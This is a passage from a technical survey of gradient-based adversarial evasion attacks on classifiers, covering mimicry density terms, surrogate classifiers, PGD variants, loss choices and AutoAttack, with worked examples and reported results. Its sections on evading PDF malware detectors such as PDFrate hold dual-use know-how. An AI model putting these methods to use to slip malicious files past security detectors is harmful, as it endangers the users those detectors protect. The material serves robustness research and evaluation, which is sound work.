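∇(f₁/f₂) = (f₂∇f₁ − f₁∇f₂)/f₂²

If both scores are positive, a step against this gradient lowers f₁ and raises f₂. If f₂ is negative, the sign of the first term flips, so the step still raises f₂, which helps the attack, but also raises f₁, which hinders it. On USPS, where f₂ was always negative, the quotient attack succeeded on 71.2% of images, compared with 38.2% for the baseline. On a different kind of model, an RBF network trained on MNIST, f₂ was also negative, and the quotient attack succeeded on 74.1% of images, compared with 79.9% for the baseline.

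The digit "0" caused similar trouble when Han and Rubinstein aimed for a chosen wrong label, because the score for "0" was always negative. They noticed that the few attempts that succeeded often started from a "6". So they first turned each image into a "6", which always worked, and then continued towards "0". This extra step doubled the success rate.

The quotient attack differs from the baseline in two ways, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The attack takes the second class into account, and it divides the scores instead of subtracting them. Han and Rubinstein reject the difference f₁ − f₂ because both scores and their difference can fall while f₁ stays on top. This shows that an attack on the difference can stall, but they don't test how often it does. Some or most of the gain from 24% to 100% may come from including the second class. The quotient is also useless with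 two classes, where one score is the negative of the other and the quotient is always −1, so the table's low success rates for "3" and "4" can't be compared with results from the quotient attack.

### Limits on any efficient attack

A better direction made the MNIST attack succeed, but there is probably no efficient attack that works on every classifier. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that an NP-complete problem arises for networks of ReLUs, units that output max(0, a) for an input a. The problem is to decide whether such a network has an input that meets given constraints on input and output. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked in polynomial time, meaning that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time method for finding solutions would also solve every other problem in the class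 NP in polynomial time.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) repaired the gaps in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one layer and one output. In their argument, the difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Once we know which units are active, the network is linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input or rule one out. But k units can have up to 2ᵏ activity patterns, and a descent run passes through only some of them.

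The proofs of hardness translate logical formulas into networks. The 3-SAT problem is to assign true or false to each variable so that every clause, an "or" of three variables or their negations, is true. Sälzer and Lange represent each variable by an input between 0 and 1. They exclude the values in between by adding units that compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at 0 and 1. An input then meets all the constraints only if it corresponds to a solution of the formula.

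The problem remains hard even with few features. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved NP-completeness in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four units per layer, although the number of layers grows with the formula. Their network's output reaches 0 somewhere if the formula has a solution and is at least ½ everywhere otherwise. Subtracting ¼ from the output turns this into an evasion problem, in which a negative score exists only if the formula has a solution.

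Each possible solution corresponds to an isolated point on the line. With two variables, these points are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16, and with 30 variables there are more than a billion. Networks with one unit per layer are easier because their score only rises or only falls along the line, so testing both ends of the interval is enough.

No polynomial-time attack can therefore find an evading input in every ReLU network that has one, unless P = NP. This applies to PGD with any polynomial number of steps and restarts, and to more elaborate methods. For example, *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) describes a polynomial-time attack on two-layer ReLU networks that uses semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. Unless P = NP, this attack must also miss evading inputs in some networks. Whether P = NP was still an open question in late November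 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

Bournez and colleagues showed that it is NP-hard even to approximate the lowest output of their networks within certain margins. For minimum-distance attacks, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate of the smallest ℓ1 change within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9, but the theorem describes how the factor grows with n and does not give an exact limit for a network of that size.

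These theorems concern the worst case and provide little information about how often PGD fails on networks that people train. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that adding random noise to every weight does not make exact verification easy for all networks, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. This suggests that the hardness does not depend on precisely tuned weights, but Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

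Some trained networks can be verified in practice. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, and so up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of activity, but the solver could ignore many of the units and proved several properties of the networks. For certain inputs, it proved that no small change would alter the network's advice, which a failed descent run cannot do. However, these networks had only five input variables, and Weng and colleagues note that checking a single input point could still take hours.

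## Pulling the attack towards legitimate samples

In the one-feature example, descent moved the input at −0.1 away from the only legitimate sample. But an attacker usually has some legitimate samples, such as ordinary emails or PDF files, and can use them to choose a better direction. Biggio and colleagues did this with the mimicry term, which estimates how densely legitimate samples lie around a point and lowers the attack's objective where they are dense.

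### The modified objective

The estimate comes from kernel density estimation, which places a bump on each known sample and averages the bumps. For n samples xᵢ that the classifier labels legitimate,

p(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h)

The bandwidth h controls the width of the bumps. The distance d may be the one in the distance bound or a different one. A true probability density would add up to 1 over the whole space, which this estimate doesn't, but the missing constant only rescales λ. The attacker then solves

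minimise F(x) = g(x) − λ p(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

In Algorithm 1, only line 4 changes: it normalises ∇g − λ∇p instead of ∇g.

Biggio and colleagues took the term "mimicry" from network intrusion detection, where mimicry attacks disguise malicious packets as normal traffic. Han and Rubinstein use the same word for any attack that aims at a chosen wrong label.

### The density gradients

For the squared ℓ2 distance, each bump is an RBF kernel with γ = 1/h, so averaging the kernel's gradient over the samples gives

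∇p(x) = −(2/(nh)) Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖₂²/h)(x − xᵢ)

Descent on F therefore pulls the input towards each legitimate sample. The pull is proportional to the distance times an exponential weight that falls with distance, so it is zero at the sample, strongest at a distance of √(h/2), and negligible far away.

For the ℓ1 distance, a small change to one feature changes the distance by the same amount, up or down. The derivative of ‖x − xᵢ‖₁ is therefore sign(x − xᵢ), taken feature by feature, and

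∇p(x) = −(1/(nh)) Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖₁/h) sign(x − xᵢ)

The 2013 paper prints (x − xᵢ) where this formula has sign(x − xᵢ), and Biggio and colleagues repeated the mistake in 2014. Suppose an input has keyword counts (2, 5, 0), a legitimate sample has (6, 3, 1), and h = 10, so the ℓ1 distance is 7. Raising either the first or the third count by one reduces the distance to 6 and raises the sample's bump from exp(−0.7) = 0.497 to exp(−0.6) = 0.549. The correct gradient therefore gives the two counts equal weight, but the printed formula gives the first count four times as much weight as the third. An attack based on the printed formula would still move towards legitimate samples, but it would put more weight on features with larger gaps. It is unclear which version the experiments used.

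If counts can only rise, the input also cannot fully match this legitimate sample. The input's second count cannot fall from 5 to 3, so the distance between them is always at least 2.

### Choosing the weight

Both gradients contain the factor 1/(nh), so a λ that works with 10 samples may have almost no effect with 1,000. Biggio and colleagues advise choosing λ so that λ/(nh) is at least comparable to the range of values g takes. In their PDF experiment, they used the 50 nearest legitimate samples and h = 10, so nh = 500, and set λ to 500.

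This rule is rough because it compares part of a gradient with a range of scores. It also describes the pull of only one sample. If all 50 samples pull a feature in the same direction, each from an ℓ1 distance of 20, their total pull is 50 × exp(−2), or about 6.8, while the slope factor of a sigmoid output is at most 0.25. With λ = 500, the density can therefore outweigh the score wherever many legitimate samples are nearby.

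### The one-feature example with mimicry

The score was g(x) = exp(−x²) − exp(−(x − 3)²) + 0.1. Take the legitimate sample at 3 as the only one the attacker knows, with the squared ℓ2 distance, h = 10 and λ = 1. The objective becomes

F(x) = g(x) − exp(−(x − 3)²/10)

At −0.1, the gradient of g is 0.20 and the new term's gradient is −0.24. Their sum is slightly negative, so descent now moves right. With steps of length 0.1, the input crosses the decision boundary on the 18th step and continues to 3. With the distance bound of 2, under which the plain attack failed, it would stop at 1.9, where the score is −0.17.

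An input at −0.15 still fails. The two gradients there are 0.29 and −0.23, so descent moves left and settles near −1.96, where g is about 0.12. The added term has shifted the peak between inputs that move left and those that move right from just left of 0 to −0.12. It has also created a local minimum in the flat region on the left, where the plain attack had none. An input at −3, which used to drift slowly away, now moves right but stops near −1.96.

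When λ is above about 1.25, the input at −0.15 reverses direction, and when λ is above about 4.7, the minimum on the left disappears. Since g has a range of about 2 and nh is 10, the rule for λ suggests a value of about 20, which would have been enough here.

Giving the density more weight does not always help. Suppose the legitimate samples are at −2 and 2 and a malicious one is at 0. With h = 10, the density has a single peak at 0, so an attack dominated by it would converge on the malicious sample. Biggio and colleagues suggested that the density could guide the search when g has no useful gradient, but that would fail here. With h below 8, the density has two separate peaks.

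A narrow bandwidth causes the opposite problem, because the pull becomes negligible even a short distance from the data. In the original example, reducing h from 10 to 1 shrinks the pull at −0.1 from 0.24 to 0.0004. Even with h = 10, the pull is only 0.00009 at −7. Algorithm 1 would still move right from there, because its steps have a fixed length and the gradient of g is even smaller. But a step of 0.1 lowers F by only about 0.00001, which could be small enough to trigger the stopping test.

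The ℓ1 version acts over a longer range, with a pull of 0.037 at a distance of 10. But it is weaker close up, and would need a λ of about 2.7 to reverse the direction of the input at −0.1.

### The cost of imitation

The route towards legitimate samples is rarely the shortest route across the boundary. In the earlier linear example, g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 and the attack started from (1, 1), 0.894 from the boundary. If the only known legitimate sample is at (1, −2) and λ is very large, the attack moves straight towards it and reaches the boundary after a distance of 2. With a bound of 1, it stops at (1, 0), where the score is still 1, so it fails to evade, although the plain attack succeeds within the same bound.

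Biggio and colleagues accepted this as a trade-off between the probability of evasion and the number of changes. In 2014, they added that the term can make the attack miss evading inputs in empty regions, which matters most when the distance bound is strict. This happens in the one-feature example if its constant is −0.1 instead of 0.1, so that the boundary encloses the malicious sample. Starting from −0.5 with a bound of 1.5, plain descent moves left to −2 and evades with a score of −0.08. With λ = 5, the attack moves right to 1 and fails to evade, with a score of 0.25.

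The handwritten-digit demonstration shows the same trade-off. With λ = 10, the score of the "3" fell more slowly than with λ = 0, but after 500 iterations the image looked like a mixture of a "3" and a "7". Biggio and colleagues noted that mimicry was not the best choice here, because the linear SVM was easy to evade without it.

### The experiment on malicious PDF files

For a more realistic test, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious PDF files from the Contagio collection and 500 legitimate ones from the web. They split the files at random into a training and a test set of 500 each, repeated this five times and averaged the results. The features were the counts of about 100 keywords. They capped the counts at 100, close to the 95th percentile of each feature, and the attack could only raise them.

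They fixed the false-positive rate at 0.5% and measured the share of malicious files that the classifier missed, for bounds from 0 to 50 added keywords. With roughly 250 legitimate files in a test set, 0.5% is about one file, so a single unusual file could shift the threshold noticeably. Averaging over five splits reduces this effect.

With λ = 0 and full knowledge of the classifier, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade the linear SVMs, whatever their regularisation. RBF SVMs were somewhat harder to evade. Descent soon stalled on the neural networks, which seemed much more robust than either kind of SVM.

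Setting λ to 500 changed the ranking. Attacks on linear SVMs became less successful at the same bound because the less direct path needed more keywords. The success rate rose significantly against an RBF SVM with γ = 1, and even more against the neural networks. Biggio and colleagues called the term critical for finding a path to evasion in the networks. At least part of the networks' apparent robustness was therefore due to the attack failing to find such a path.

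The gradient formulas suggest that the density term helps when a network's output is saturated. ∇g is then close to zero, so the density gradient determines almost the whole direction. The input moves towards legitimate files until it reaches a region where the score changes noticeably, and from there both gradients contribute. F also keeps falling while g is flat, so the stopping test no longer ends the run immediately.

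Many of the keywords whose counts the attack most often changed appear mainly in legitimate files. Biggio and colleagues questioned whether a detector could rely on a file's logical structure alone.

### Attacking through a surrogate classifier

All these results assume that the attacker knows the trained classifier. In the limited-knowledge version, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier, but neither its parameters nor its training data. They collect their own samples, label them with the target classifier, and train a surrogate classifier of the same type on the labelled samples. They then run the descent on the surrogate's score and submit the result to the target.

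Biggio and colleagues gave the attacker 100 samples, a fifth as many as in the target's training set, and trained five surrogates for each split. They penalised training errors heavily in the surrogate SVMs so that they would reproduce the target's labels. Without mimicry, the attacks evaded the targets only slightly less often than with full knowledge. Training the surrogates on the files' true labels instead of the target's labels gave similar results, because the targets classified almost every test file correctly.

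These surrogates were trained on samples from the same collection as the target's, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. Šrndić and Laskov tested a harder case in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*. They trained an SVM on PDF files they had gathered separately, and it reached 99.5% accuracy on that data but only 61% on the data used to train their target. The survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) concludes that gradient attacks are less effective when the attacker has to learn a surrogate, but can still be very effective.

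Biggio and colleagues expected mimicry to be particularly useful with a surrogate, because a surrogate's score is most reliable near the data. Their results do not isolate this benefit. Mimicry lowered the success rate against linear SVMs even with surrogates. It raised the success rate against neural networks even when the attacker knew the exact score, so at least some of that gain came from escaping flat regions.

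### Later uses of density terms

In their survey, Biggio and Roli restated the attack for several classes and left out the mimicry term. Others kept it or developed similar terms.

Šrndić and Laskov used the gradient attack against PDFrate, an online detector based on a random forest. A random forest has no useful gradient, so they ran the descent on a surrogate RBF SVM and submitted the results to PDFrate. Before the attack, PDFrate gave 97 of the 100 malicious files a score of 100%. When the attacker had neither the detector's training data nor its type of classifier, the median score fell to 34%. Copying the features of a legitimate file, chosen as the best of 30 for each attack, lowered the median to 42%. With the detector's training data, the gradient attack lowered it to 29%.

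The comparison favours the gradient attack, but it includes no run with λ = 0, so it doesn't show how much the density term contributed. The term also failed to keep every feature plausible. In one published example, the attack produced a file size of −426,760 and a version number of −4. An input can be close to legitimate samples in most features and impossible in one, so the feasible set still needs explicit limits.

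Density terms can also defeat detectors that themselves rely on density. One such detector, by Feinman and colleagues, looks at the activations in a network's last hidden layer and flags an input if few training samples of the predicted class lie nearby. Carlini and Wagner, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), added this penalty to a minimum-distance attack:

max(−log p(x) − ε, 0)

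Here p is the density of the activations, and ε is the median of −log p over the training set. The penalty disappears once the input has a higher density than half of the training samples. On MNIST, the attack evaded the detector, but the mean ℓ2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice. A random sample of 100 training images was enough to estimate the density. An attacker with separate data, 5% the size of the training set, succeeded with the same amount of change. On the colour images of CIFAR, the attack didn't need the penalty, because 80% of ordinary adversarial examples already had a higher density than the originals.

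The logarithm also keeps the pull from vanishing. In the one-feature example, −log p(x) is (x − 3)²/10, whose gradient grows with distance from 3. At −7 the gradient has size 2, compared with 0.00009 for the original term. With λ = 1, the input at −0.15 would now reach 3, and a λ of about 1.2, instead of 4.7, would be enough for every starting point on the left to reach it.

*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) replaces the bumps with a trained image generator. It draws adversarial images from the product of two distributions, one tied to the classifier under attack and the other to a generative model such as a diffusion model. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the most probable images minimise a classifier term plus a density term, as in F.

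Research on explaining classifiers, where Golland's method began, also uses density terms. A counterfactual explanation is a modified input that would receive the desired label, such as a rejected loan application changed so that the model would approve it. It is of little use if another equally accurate model would still reject the application, which resembles the attacker's problem with a surrogate. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) therefore looks for changes that lead to dense regions at every permitted level of agreement among a set of models. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) estimates the density by training a model to tell real samples from random noise. Too large a share of noise makes the permitted region needlessly small, while too small a share lets in outliers.

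### Enclosing the legitimate class

Based on their analysis, Biggio and colleagues also proposed penalising a classifier during training for "blind spots", regions that it labels legitimate even though they contain little data. If a classifier labels an input legitimate only when it lies close to known legitimate samples, the attacker has to imitate those samples instead of moving into an empty region. This may be impossible, because a malicious file must still contain a working exploit. They expected the defence to improve security but produce more false positives.

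In the one-feature example, raising the constant from 0.1 to 0.5 shrinks the range of inputs labeled legitimate from 1.66–4.52 to 2.18–3.83. An input at −0.1 then has to move 2.28 instead of 1.76 to reach that range. But the score of a legitimate input at 2 rises from −0.25 to 0.15, making it a false positive.

*Improving the Security of Image Manipulation Detection through One-and-a-half-class Multiple Classification* (Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi, 2019) tests a form of enclosure that Biggio and colleagues proposed in 2015 to detect spam and malware. It combines a two-class SVM with one SVM trained only on untouched images and another trained only on manipulated ones. A final SVM learns what the three outputs look like for untouched images and rejects everything else. Without attacks, the combined classifier was almost as accurate as the two-class SVM.

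An attack on the two-class SVM fooled that SVM every time and the combined system never. An attack aimed at the combined system also succeeded on all 100 images in each task, but it had to change them more:

| Manipulation to hide | Mean squared change, two-class SVM | Mean squared change, combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Median filtering | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Contrast enhancement | 0.27 | 0.43 |

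On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, even 0.60 corresponds to a typical change of less than one level per pixel, so the attacker needed a larger change but could still hide it. The enclosure could also have been tighter, since the SVM trained only on untouched images accepted just 1% to 23% of the images that fooled the combined system. However, that SVM makes more mistakes on ordinary images when used alone.

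In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019), Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks. They trained RBF SVMs on the activations of three layers and combined their outputs with another RBF SVM, whose scores fall as an input moves away from the training data. The system rejects an input if no class scores above a threshold, which they set to reject 10% of unmodified images. Their attack lowers the true class's score and raises the highest score among the other classes, ignoring the rejection option. This draws the input towards another class's training data without a separate mimicry term. The defence worked against small changes, but with larger ones the SVMs could no longer distinguish the altered images from real images of the wrong class.

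An attack that ignores the rejection region can get stuck in it. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor and colleagues re-examined Deep Neural Rejection and found that the attack sometimes got stuck this way and had also stopped before converging. When they ran it for longer and changed its objective to avoid the rejection region, the measured robust accuracy fell from 75% to 3%.

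## Restarts, loss functions and step sizes against deep networks

Attacks on deep networks rarely use a density term. They try to get past bad local minima by starting from several points, following a different function of the network's outputs or varying the step size. Most attacks in this literature maximise a loss that is high when the network is wrong, rather than minimising a score. This is the same as minimising the negative of the loss, so bad local minima of the score become local maxima of the loss.

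### Random starts

With random restarts, the attacker runs PGD from several random points in the feasible set and succeeds if any run evades. In the one-feature example with an input at −0.1 and a distance bound of 2, plain descent always ended at −2.1. A random point in the allowed range has a 47.5% chance of being to the right of the peak, and descent from there evades. Five random starts would all fail about 4% of the time.

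In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used restarts to explore the loss of networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each of several images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ℓ∞ ball until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, without outliers. But the runs ended about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dipped between them. The loss therefore had many separate local maxima of similar height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks.

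"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledges that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. If the starting points that lead to such a maximum fill a millionth of the ball, 100,000 random starts will miss it about 90% of the time. All the paper's runs also maximised the same loss, so they could not reveal a weakness in that loss.

Even small differences in the final loss can matter when an image is close to the decision boundary. On one robust MNIST network, accuracy under attack was 93.2% with 40 steps from one start, 90.4% with 40 steps from each of 20 starts, and 89.3% with 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

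Later results vary by network. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the steps to 100 lowered a CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but adding 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure comes from a sample of 1,000 images, which may have been harder than average. By contrast, the network in *MemLoss* (2025) kept 52.10% accuracy after 1,000 steps and 51.86% after 40 steps with 10 restarts.

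### Cross-entropy and logit differences

Most PGD attacks maximise cross-entropy, which is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the true class y. The network computes the probabilities from its logits z: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The gradient of the loss is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits:

∇CE = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summing over the wrong classes

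Suppose three classes have logits (5, 3, 1), and the first is the true class. The probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the weights are −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016. A step lowers the true logit and raises the other two, mainly the second.

Multiplying all the logits by 10 never changes a label, but it reduces the first two weights to about two billionths. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y then rounds to 1, so the weight of the true logit becomes exactly zero. Multiplying by 10 again makes all three weights zero, which leaves the attack with no gradient to follow. A sigmoid output saturates in the same way. A sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so small weights do no harm until they round to zero.

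The difference z₂ − z₁ avoids this problem. Its weights are −1, 1 and 0 whatever the size of the logits, and it is positive exactly when the second class has a higher logit than the first. With more classes, the attack uses the highest wrong logit minus the true class's logit, which is often called the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated saturation on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. They also objected that the CW loss still depends on the scale of the logits, which a defence could in principle exploit. Their alternative is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

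DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits (5, 3, 1), the loss is −2/4 = −0.5, and it is the same for (50, 30, 10) because the scale cancels.

The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and even then it can misdirect the attack. For logits (5, 3, 3), with the true class first, the loss is −1 and stays at −1 if the true logit falls to 4, so the gradient with respect to that logit is zero. The loss can also rise without progress towards evasion. In the original example, lowering the third logit from 1 to −5 raises the loss to −0.2, but the true class still leads by 2.

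Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. With their own version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.00% for cross-entropy, 49.46% for CW and 48.53% for DLR. On individual networks, CW was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. For ℓ2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

DLR has done less well on newer networks with many classes. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 29 leading networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. On 8 of the 11 ImageNet networks, PGD with DLR was weaker than PGD with cross-entropy. The paper's own loss, the probability margin, is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the true class. It gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 29 networks,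 and on ImageNet that accuracy was on average 1.22 points lower than with the best of the other losses. However, this loss saturates just as cross-entropy does, and for the logits (50, 30, 10) its weights are also a few billionths. Its advantage on adversarially trained networks, which learn from inputs found by an attack, may not carry over to networks with extreme logits.

These results are the clearest evidence against Mądry and colleagues' conclusion that a network that withstands PGD on cross-entropy should withstand every gradient attack. With the same 100 steps of PGD, replacing cross-entropy with the probability margin lowered robust accuracy by 1.2 to 8.4 points. The maxima of cross-entropy may well be of similar height, but that doesn't show how well a network withstands attacks that use another loss.

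### Auto-PGD

A fixed step size has to suit the whole run, but large steps overshoot the maxima and small ones may never reach the edge of the feasible set. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that on tabular cybersecurity data, ten PGD steps of 0.01 were weaker than the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single sign step of length ε. The bound was 0.30, and ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.10. This explains the result more simply than clipping, the reason given in the paper. With steps of 0.05 or more, PGD was the stronger attack.

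Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, leaves only the number of iterations to the user. Each iteration first computes an ordinary projected step from x_k to a point z, then moves to

x_{k+1} = Π( x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}) )

The last term is momentum, which adds a quarter of the previous move to three quarters of the ordinary step. If a feature has just risen by 0.4 and the ordinary step would lower it by 0.4, it falls by only 0.2. This damps oscillation, which is useful because the first steps have size 2ε, enough to cross the whole ℓ∞ ball.

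Auto-PGD decides whether to halve the step size at checkpoints that become more frequent towards the end. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size in either of two cases:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

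After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point found so far, because short steps are only useful near a good point. In the earlier example with score x² − 0.02 and steps of 0.3, the input alternated between 0.1 and −0.2. Only half the steps lowered the score, so the rule would halve the step size and return the input to 0.1. Without momentum, the next step would reach −0.05, where the score is lower than at 0.1 or −0.2.

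Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD, which used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with CW and 35 with DLR. On average, it left robust accuracy only 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than the best fixed setting did. Changing from cross-entropy to DLR lowered robust accuracy by more than 4 points, so the loss mattered more than the step size.

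Liang and colleagues argue that 100 iterations are too few. When they allowed 500 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD usually found its best point after iteration 100. But its step-size schedule scales with the total number of iterations, and in a run of 500 the first checkpoint comes at iteration 110. So a late best point is normal in a long run and doesn't show how much a run planned for 100 iterations would miss.

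### Starting outside the final ball

The ℓ1 attack by Croce and Hein searches balls of radius 3ε and 2ε before the final ball of radius ε, which makes good points on the final ball's edges easier to reach. Within each stage, the attack updates the step size after every 4% of the iterations. If the number of features it changes per step has fallen by more than 5%, it resets the step size to its initial value and returns to the best point. Otherwise, it divides the step size by 1.5, down to a fixed minimum. The step size can therefore grow again, unlike in Auto-PGD.

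A larger ball doesn't help if descent leads away from the evading inputs. In the one-feature example, an attack with steps of fixed length and bounds of 6, 4 and 2 would move the input from −0.1 to −6.1. The projections would then bring it back to −4.1 and finally to −2.1, where it got stuck before. A random start could still land on the other side of the peak.

### Targeted runs and diversified starts

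The CW and DLR losses target whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, but that class may not be the easiest to reach. Suppose the true class has a logit of 5 and two other classes, A and B, have logits of 4 and 2. Moving one unit of ℓ2 distance in the best direction for each class closes the gap to A by 0.5 and the gap to B by 3. If the logits are linear, A is 2 units away and B is only 1. With a distance bound of 1.5, an attack on A fails even though an evading input exists within the bound.

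A targeted run fixes the wrong class in advance, so with ten classes, nine runs cover every possibility. Croce and Hein changed the DLR loss for targeted runs because, with the third-ranked class as the target, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the loss would always be −1. They replaced z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, so the targeted version needs at least four classes.

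Targeted Auto-PGD did better than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks outside MNIST, by up to 12.5 points. The choice of target may not explain the whole gain, because the targeted version also had more iterations (nine runs of 100, compared with five untargeted starts). On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better.

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to attack separately, so attacks usually target the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) instead divides each class's gap by the rate at which a step can close it, as in the example above. The paper's attack, MALT, computes this ratio for the 100 classes with the highest logits and targets the nine with the smallest ratios. On two ImageNet images where the usual choice had failed, MALT succeeded with classes whose logits ranked 18th and 52nd.

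This ranking assumes that the network is close to linear over the distance of the attack. Melamed and colleagues found that the logits of robust networks roughly followed a linear approximation along the path to an evading input. Their theorem about the best target is for ℓ2, but their experiments used ℓ∞ bounds. For a linear network under ℓ∞, the exact rate would be the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries.

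An attack can also vary its runs by choosing their starting points more deliberately than with uniform noise. The fast adaptive boundary (FAB) attack, which looks for the smallest evading change, places new starts at half the distance of the best solution so far (*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019)). Xie and colleagues vary the loss for the first 25 of 100 steps. Restarts alternate between lowering the true class's probability and raising the highest wrong-class probability, then all maximise the probability margin. In each phase, the step size falls smoothly from 2ε towards zero. Their main results use a single restart, so they don't show how much the alternation helps.

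### AutoAttack and the results of 2020

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack and fixed all their settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, one run of 100 iterations
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, 100 iterations against each of nine classes
- FAB, also 100 iterations against each of nine classes
- Square Attack, a random search without gradients, with 5,000 queries

An input counts as robust only if all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers on defences. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 iterations. They also tested six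 networks with random components, three of them at two bounds each. For the other three networks, they averaged the gradient over 20 evaluations at each step of Auto-PGD. The measured accuracy was lower than originally reported in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven.

The table shows robust accuracy in percent for two networks by Mądry and colleagues and one each by Atzmon, Pang and Xiao and their colleagues.

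| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |
| Atzmon, CIFAR-10 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
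| Xiao, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The claimed robust accuracy of the networks by Mądry and colleagues fell only slightly. On Pang's network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy almost always failed, although every image had an evading input within the bound. On Xiao's network, FAB found no evading inputs, and random search did better than any gradient attack. Random search was also the best single attack on Mądry's MNIST network, so even a perfect gradient attack on one loss would not be a complete test.

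AutoAttack can miss evading inputs too, so its result is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. For one MNIST network, a proof guaranteed robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so missed inputs can inflate AutoAttack's figure by at most 0.64 points. Few networks have such a tight guarantee. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

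### Stronger and cheaper attacks since then

Newer attacks mostly match AutoAttack with less computation. Melamed and colleagues count up to 9,727 passes through the network per image for AutoAttack and 1,900 for MALT. On nine robust networks, MALT lowered robust accuracy by 0 to 0.07 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. On ImageNet, it was about five times faster, but a gain of 0.06 points there is only three images out of 5,000.

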